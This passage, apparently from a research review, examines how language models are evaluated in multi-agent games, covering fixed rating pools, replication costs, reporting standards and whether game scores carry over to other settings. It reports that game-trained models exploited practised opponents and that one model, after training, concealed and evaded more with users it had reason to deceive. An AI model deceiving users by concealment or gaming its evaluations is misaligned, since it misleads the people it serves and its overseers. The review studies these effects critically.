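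The new agent's rating starts at the usual TrueSkill value of 25 and changes as it plays, while its opponents' ratings stay fixed at their values from the final stage of the competition. Two developers can therefore test their agents a year apart and compare the results, which they couldn't safely do on a live leaderboard.

In the small pool, RLGaming supplies an opponent in 24 of the 36 Prisoner's Dilemma games. Its fine-tuned agents tended to defect all the time, so a new agent's score may largely reflect how it handles a habitual defector. In Codenames, a third of the games pair the new agent with STARS, whose errors ended about a quarter of its games in the final stage. *MINDGAMES* advises treating the Secret Mafia rating as a local estimate and looking at the errors first.

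A fixed pool also gets easier as models improve. An agent built on one of the best models of late 2026 might win nearly every game, and two such agents would get similar ratings even if one was much better.

Developers can also train against these exact opponents as often as they like, so their agents may learn to beat only those opponents. *MINDGAMES* reports that RLGaming's agents had overfitted to particular troop allocations in Colonel Blotto, and that many trained agents seemed to exploit the opponents they had practised against. Organisers could keep a few opponents secret and check whether an agent does much worse against them. Before replacing old opponents, they could have the new ones play them, so that ratings from before and after the change can be compared.

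### What a repeat costs

Provost and colleagues paid about $5,200 to have 14 models play 5,000 poker hands each. The runs took about 1,930 hours in total. GPT-5.4 took 636 of those hours, or more than 26 days if it played its hands one after another. Patel spent about $20,000 building his Blood on the Clocktower benchmark and running the games, or about $52 for each of the 386 games behind his ranking. Few researchers would spend that much to check someone else's result, especially when they could test a newer model instead.

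Smaller models make repetition much cheaper. He and colleagues paid about $170 in API fees for SocialGym's tournament of 4,588 matches, or less than four cents a match, and about $630 for the whole study. These figures exclude the cost of running the seven open models on their own hardware. A random fifth of the matches gave nearly the same overall ranking, and repeating that many would cost about $34 in fees. However, the results that attract the most attention usually come from expensive models.

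### What to publish

Most of what another researcher needs costs almost nothing to save while the games are running.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Environment | Package release, game label, number of players and every changed setting |
| Prompts | The exact text for each role, including any notes, examples or advice |
| Model | The exact version or file, the dates of the runs, and settings such as temperature, reasoning effort and maximum reply length |
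| Seeds | The seed for each match and what it controls |
| Schedule | Who played whom, in which seats and roles, and how often |
| Invalid moves | Retries, default moves and forfeits, with counts for each agent |
| Transcripts | Every observation, full reply and extracted move, plus the final rewards |
| Cost | Fees, tokens used, running time and hardware |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for each result, and the spread across prompts and repeated runs |

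He and colleagues come close to this standard for their open models. They give the serving software and its version, the numerical precision, the amount of text a model could read and the maximum length of a reply. They also say that they count an unreadable reply as no action and replay the match if a request to a provider fails. Without the last detail, a reader couldn't tell whether a provider's outage had made a model lose some games.

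Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody can rerun its games, so transcripts become more valuable with time. The MindGames organisers released records of 29,571 games, including every observation and action. Researchers can use these records to test a new measure of deception on agents that may no longer be available to play. A few games from the live competition are missing, so ratings calculated from the records can differ slightly from the original leaderboard.

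## Testing whether scores carry over beyond the games

A Werewolf rating can be stable and repeatable but useless for predicting how a model would behave in a meeting. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting where researchers measured it. Kelly's statement that Werewolf tests "the same capabilities agents need to collaborate effectively with humans" is a claim about external validity, and the announcement supports it only with examples of good play in Werewolf.

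Researchers can look for better evidence in three ways. The easiest is to check whether models that do well in games also do well on other tests, because scores for many models already exist. But some models are better than others at nearly everything, and that alone can make their scores correlate.

Another test is to train a model on games and see whether it improves at other tasks. This gives better evidence of cause and effect, but it only shows whether games can teach a useful skill. A model's rank in the games could still be a poor measure of that skill.

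Finally, researchers can record models' game scores and then watch the same models deal with people or do real work. Only this method directly tests a claim like Kelly's. Even then, a result for haggling over used cars might not hold for salary negotiations.

### Correlations with other tests

He et al. compared the SocialGym ratings of their ten models with scores on six outside tests. MMLU-Pro and GPQA test academic knowledge and reasoning. ToMBench and FANToM use multiple-choice questions about what the characters in a story or conversation know and believe. ConfAIde and PrivacyLens test whether a model recognises when sharing private information would be inappropriate. The table shows the rank correlations.

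| SocialGym rating | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | ToMBench | FANToM | ConfAIde | PrivacyLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role games | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Normal-form games | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Economic games | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.41 | −0.12 | 0.61 |

With only ten models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The only correlations in the table above that level are between the hidden-role ratings and four of the tests. With 18 correlations in the table, the 0.61 between economic games and PrivacyLens could easily be due to chance.

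The zero correlations for economic games don't show that bargaining is a separate skill either. The economic-games ranking barely distinguishes nine of the ten models, so it is mostly noise and won't correlate with other measures whether or not the skills are related.

He and colleagues suspect that current training methods improve reasoning and theory of mind, both useful in hidden-role games, more than they improve strategic play in normal-form, economic and bluffing games. They may be right, but hidden-role scores correlate about as strongly with exam scores as with theory of mind scores, so it could also be that capable models win at Werewolf and pass exams for the same general reasons.

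### Controlling for general ability

The ten models differ enormously. Qwen3-1.7B gets 41% on MMLU-Pro and GPT-5-mini gets 83%. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is its general ability plus some unrelated noise. The correlation between the tests is then

*G*² / (*G*² + *N*²),

where *G* is the standard deviation of general ability among the models and *N* is the standard deviation of the noise. If *G* is three times *N*, the correlation is 0.9, although the tests have no specific skill in common. Among models that are closer in ability, with *G* equal to *N*, it falls to 0.5.

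A control would be to compare models of equal general ability and check whether those with better theory of mind scores still play better. SocialGym includes three models with similar MMLU-Pro scores.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | ToMBench | Hidden-role rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 66.9% | 74.5% | 1054 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.8% | 67.3% | 1046 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.2% | 63.8% | 917 |

The ratings rank the models in the same order as ToMBench, which is mildly encouraging. But three models are too few to show much, and ToMBench may overstate the ability of Qwen3-4B, which is far smaller than Gemma3-27B.

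A partial correlation applies the same idea to all ten models. If *r*_GT is the correlation between game ratings and theory of mind scores, *r*_GM the one between game ratings and MMLU-Pro, and *r*_TM the one between theory of mind scores and MMLU-Pro, the partial correlation is

(*r*_GT − *r*_GM *r*_TM) / √((1 − *r*_GM²)(1 − *r*_TM²)).

For hidden-role games and ToMBench, the three values are 0.90, 0.81 and 0.83, which give a partial correlation of about 0.7, so there seems to be a link that MMLU-Pro doesn't explain. But with only ten models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, so the link could be anything from trivial to very strong. ToMBench may also just be a better measure of general ability than MMLU-Pro. Settling this would take many more models, several general tests, and preferably a group of models at about the same level.

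He and colleagues got a more informative result by measuring how often the informed players kept the secret instead of how often they won. In Chameleon, this meant keeping the secret word out of their clues, and in Spyfall, keeping the location out of public discussion. The rates for Chameleon and Spyfall correlated at 0.85 and 0.91 respectively with FANToM and at 0.76 and 0.65 with PrivacyLens, but only at 0.34 to 0.51 with the two exams. If general ability were the whole explanation, the correlations with the exams should have been about as high as those with FANToM.

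The Chameleon measure covers only the clues, though, so it misses that the strongest models leaked the word in the discussion instead.

ConfAIde scores also disagreed with scores on the other privacy test, with correlations of −0.32 and 0.09. He et al. attribute this to ConfAIde's scoring, which counts a reply as a leak if it mentions the secret's owner at all, even if the name appears only in the model's explanation of how it is protecting that person. When they scored only the message the model proposed to send, the correlations rose to 0.37 and 0.73. The correction is sensible, but a new study should set the scoring rule before anyone sees the correlations.

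### From games to mathematics

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three TextArena games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a resource-trading game called Simple Negotiation. One model plays both sides, so its opponent improves along with it. After each game, the training makes the winner's replies more likely and the loser's less likely.

Some roles, such as going first in Kuhn poker, are harder than others. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the rewards for each role in each game, and the model learns from the difference between its reward and that average. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

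The training included no mathematics problems. The researchers then gave the models six mathematics tests, plus GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The table shows the average score across all eight. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of each model to imitate 25,000 games played by the larger Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
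| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The study has good controls. Training against an opponent that moved at random failed completely, so rewards for arbitrary play aren't enough. Training against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, improved reasoning less than self-play did, even though the model's win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%. A model's game score can therefore rise a lot while its reasoning outside the game improves much less.

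The three base models, which had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points. The two models that had already been trained to follow instructions gained 2.0 and 1.4 points.

Before training, the base model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 17.5% of tic-tac-toe games and 21.5% of Kuhn poker games, while a player that moved at random won 24.5% and 31.3%. A model that does worse than random play is probably failing to produce valid moves. Part of what it learned in training may therefore have been to finish its reasoning and state an answer clearly, which helps on any exam. The ordinary instruction-tuned version, with no game training, won 57.6% of its matches against Gemini across six games, and the version trained on all three games won 59.5%.

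Liu and colleagues propose a more interesting explanation, that games teach habits of reasoning. They used GPT-4.1 to look for such habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model they studied worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These habits became more common as the mathematics scores rose, but that doesn't show they caused the rise. One way to find out would be to train the same base model on a simple task with the same answer format but no opponent, and see how much of the gain remains.

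None of the eight tests measures social reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.4 after training on Kuhn poker alone, so adding tic-tac-toe and negotiation raised the score by about one point. The results are fairly good evidence that training on games can improve reasoning in models with little other training, but not that a high negotiation score in TextArena reflects an ability to negotiate elsewhere.

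### From some social games to others

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses SocialGym to test whether training on some hidden-role games helps with others. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolf, Undercover and Insider, then tested it on Spyfall, The Resistance and Chameleon.

The model first imitated turns from 292 games won by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o or Gemma3-27B. It then learned from its own results, playing one seat while frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates and Gemma3-27B played the other side. The model played each starting deal eight times, and training reinforced what it did in its better-than-average attempts. The table shows win rates against Gemma3-27B.

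| Version of Qwen3-4B | Trained games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Strategy advice from GPT-5 in the prompt | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| Imitation only | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Main run, 180 steps | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| Main run, 240 steps | 85.6% | 44.7% |
| Second run, 180 steps | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Ten lighter runs, 240 steps (average) | 75.0% | 45.8% |

The improvement on the trained games is large and appeared in every run. The 54.4% on the held-out games is a best case because the researchers picked the 180-step version for doing best on those same games, as they acknowledge. When they repeated the training, the result at 180 steps was no better than with no training. The ten lighter runs are a better guide because the researchers evaluated each of them at a fixed point. All ten beat the imitation-only model on the held-out games, by about six points on average.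 So some skill carries over to new hidden-role games, but much less than the 54.4% suggests.

The trained model's rating across 17 SocialGym games rose by 42 points, but the gain came from the hidden-role games. Its ratings in the normal-form, bluffing and social strategy games didn't change significantly.

The researchers also tested the model against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played against in training. On the honest side, its win rate across all six games rose from 40.8% after imitation to 57.2% after the full training, about the same gain as against Gemma. On the hidden side, its win rate stayed at 37.5%, although against Gemma it had risen from 51.9% to 74.4%. The model's improvement at finding hidden players carried over to a new opponent, but it had mainly become better at deceiving Gemma.

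Some of what the model learned would look strange to a person. In one Werewolf game, the Seer told the village it was suspicious that Kathleen and Laura were pushing to target Shirley. The other three villagers, including Shirley, repeated the accusation word for word, so Shirley referred to herself by name. All four then voted out Kathleen, who was a werewolf. Repeating a speech is an efficient way for copies of one model to coordinate their votes. Near-verbatim repeats rose from 19% of speeches after imitation to 43% after 180 steps.

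The study also includes a test outside the games, AI-LieDar, in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product it is selling. The table shows how the models behaved in 290 conversations.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Partly deceptive | Outright false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| Imitation only | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| Main run, 240 steps | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

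Outside the games, learning from game results made the model tell fewer outright lies but conceal or evade more, with no significant change in how truthful it was. Its play as a hidden player had changed similarly: it made fewer statements it knew to be false, but more accusations that it knew were wrong and that other players couldn't check. This is some evidence that a style of deception learned in games can appear outside them, which is relevant to the argument that lying in a game is very different from lying to a user.

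The evidence is limited because another model, GPT-6-Luna, played the human and judged the replies. The change after imitation may also have little to do with games, since the model was copying the manner of GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma. Training a separate copy of the model on ordinary conversations from those models would show how much of the change comes from copying their manner.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) rewarded models for working out other players' roles and for influencing those players, and used the win rate as a separate test. The score for working out roles rose from about 0.05 to 0.70, and the models also won more. This suggests that working out roles helps models win these games. Because the starting score was so close to zero, the improvement may have come partly from learning to state guesses properly, although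 the researchers say that the training did more than fix formatting.

### High ranks from narrow training

The MindGames competition shows how much an agent can raise its score by practising the games it is tested on. *MINDGAMES* reports that the team In2AI trained Qwen3-8B on Colonel Blotto, Codenames and the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The model finished first in the unrestricted division of that track, ahead of a prompted GPT-5. The top two scores, 38.0 and 37.1, are too close to show that In2AI's agent was better, but a model of that size would not normally match GPT-5 on a difficult task.

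In2AI tailored its method to the competition. The team gave partial credit for rounds won in Colonel Blotto, chose training opponents of suitable difficulty, and tuned for each game how randomly the model picked its words. This was good engineering, but it is a reason not to infer much from the results about the model's abilities elsewhere.

Another entrant built a network with 6.8 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of In2AI's model, and it won 78.4% of its Colonel Blotto games. Language models helped to train the network but made none of its decisions during play. The organisers chose Colonel Blotto to test how well a player models its opponent. The network may do that within the game, but it cannot answer questions about other social situations, such as how a colleague will react to bad news.

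He, Li and colleagues provide an even clearer case. Their training on three party games raised Qwen3-1.7B's rating across the 17 SocialGym games from 922 to 1056, almost level with GPT-4o's 1066. Before the training, the small model scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, against 75% for GPT-4o, and the training is unlikely to have closed that gap. If several of SocialGym's ten models had been trained this way, its ratings would probably have correlated much less with the exam scores.

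The scores still have meaning, but what a high score implies depends on how the player got it. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but chess is no worse a test of people, because people become good at it in a different way. A leaderboard should therefore state whether each agent trained on the benchmark's games, and organisers could add a few unpublished games that nobody can practise.

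The Concordia Contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), attempted this kind of test. Agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar situations where the players' interests partly conflicted. An agent that does well under those conditions is less likely to have memorised a trick that works on one opponent. But the partners and situations are still simulated, so success shows that an agent's skill carries over to new games, not that it carries over to situations outside games.

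### Games as evidence of general capability

The correlations that make game scores hard to interpret as measures of social skill are useful to someone interested in general capability. A model not trained for Blood on the Clocktower has to learn long rules, remember who said what, notice contradictions, plan several days ahead and persuade others, all in the same game. Exams usually test these abilities separately. Opponents also exploit weaknesses that an exam writer may not have thought of. Hidden-role ratings agree well with exam scores even though the games ask no academic questions, and newer general models have become much better at Clocktower and lose less at poker. Games can also keep separating strong models after those models all score near the maximum on exams.

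The case against starts from the same correlations. If game ratings mostly rank models in the same order as exams, they add little, and an exam is much simpler to run than a tournament. Where the rankings differ, nobody knows what the difference predicts. Gemini 3 Pro Preview placed first in chess and Werewolf but did poorly at poker, which is hard to explain if the games all measure one general capability. Giving a model a page of advice can also change its rating as much as switching to a better model, and practice on three games can raise a tiny model to the level of GPT-4o.

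Each argument is right about a different comparison. When one model beats another by a wide margin across many kinds of games, and neither was trained on them, the winner is very probably the more capable model in general. When two leading models score close together, or an agent has practised the games, the ranking is weak evidence of anything beyond the games. Neither argument establishes whether the scores reflect social skill, because a model could win through good memory and careful logic.

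### People and real work

Neither SocialGym nor the study that trained models on it involved human players. He et al. leave open whether the abilities they measure carry over to people. They also note that many real interactions, such as settling a disagreement or building trust over years, have no clear winner.

The experiment by Akata and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. The prompt that got GPT-4 to take turns with a program in the Battle of the Sexes also helped when GPT-4 played the game with people. So an improvement found with a scripted partner can carry over to human ones, although this is one game and one old model.

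There are good reasons to expect models to get different results with people than with other models. The people who played Mafia in the study by Kao and colleagues wrote far shorter messages than GPT-4o did, and a model that has learned to argue with other models may have little practice with partners who say so little. People may also resent a hard bargain and refuse to deal again, which wouldn't affect the score in a single game. And a villager who repeats a neighbour's accusation word for word would probably make human players suspicious.

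A direct test of bargaining scores wouldn't need to be complicated. Researchers could rate a set of models in a negotiation game, then have each one negotiate the same purchase with perhaps 50 people. For each model, they would record its own gain, the other side's gain, and whether people would deal with it again. They could then fit

*y* = *a* + *bM* + *cS*,

where *y* is a model's average result with people, *M* is its score on a general exam and *S* is its game rating. If *c* is clearly above zero, the game rating helps to predict the outcome in a way that the exam doesn't. If only *b* is, a buyer choosing a negotiating agent could skip the games and look at the exam.

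The hard part is finding enough models. A study would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.5 between game rating and results with people, and about 85 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.3. Ten versions of one model would provide less evidence than ten unrelated models, because the versions share most of their strengths and weaknesses. The study should also run each negotiation under the same prompt as the game. Otherwise, if scores didn't carry over, the change of prompt might be the only reason.
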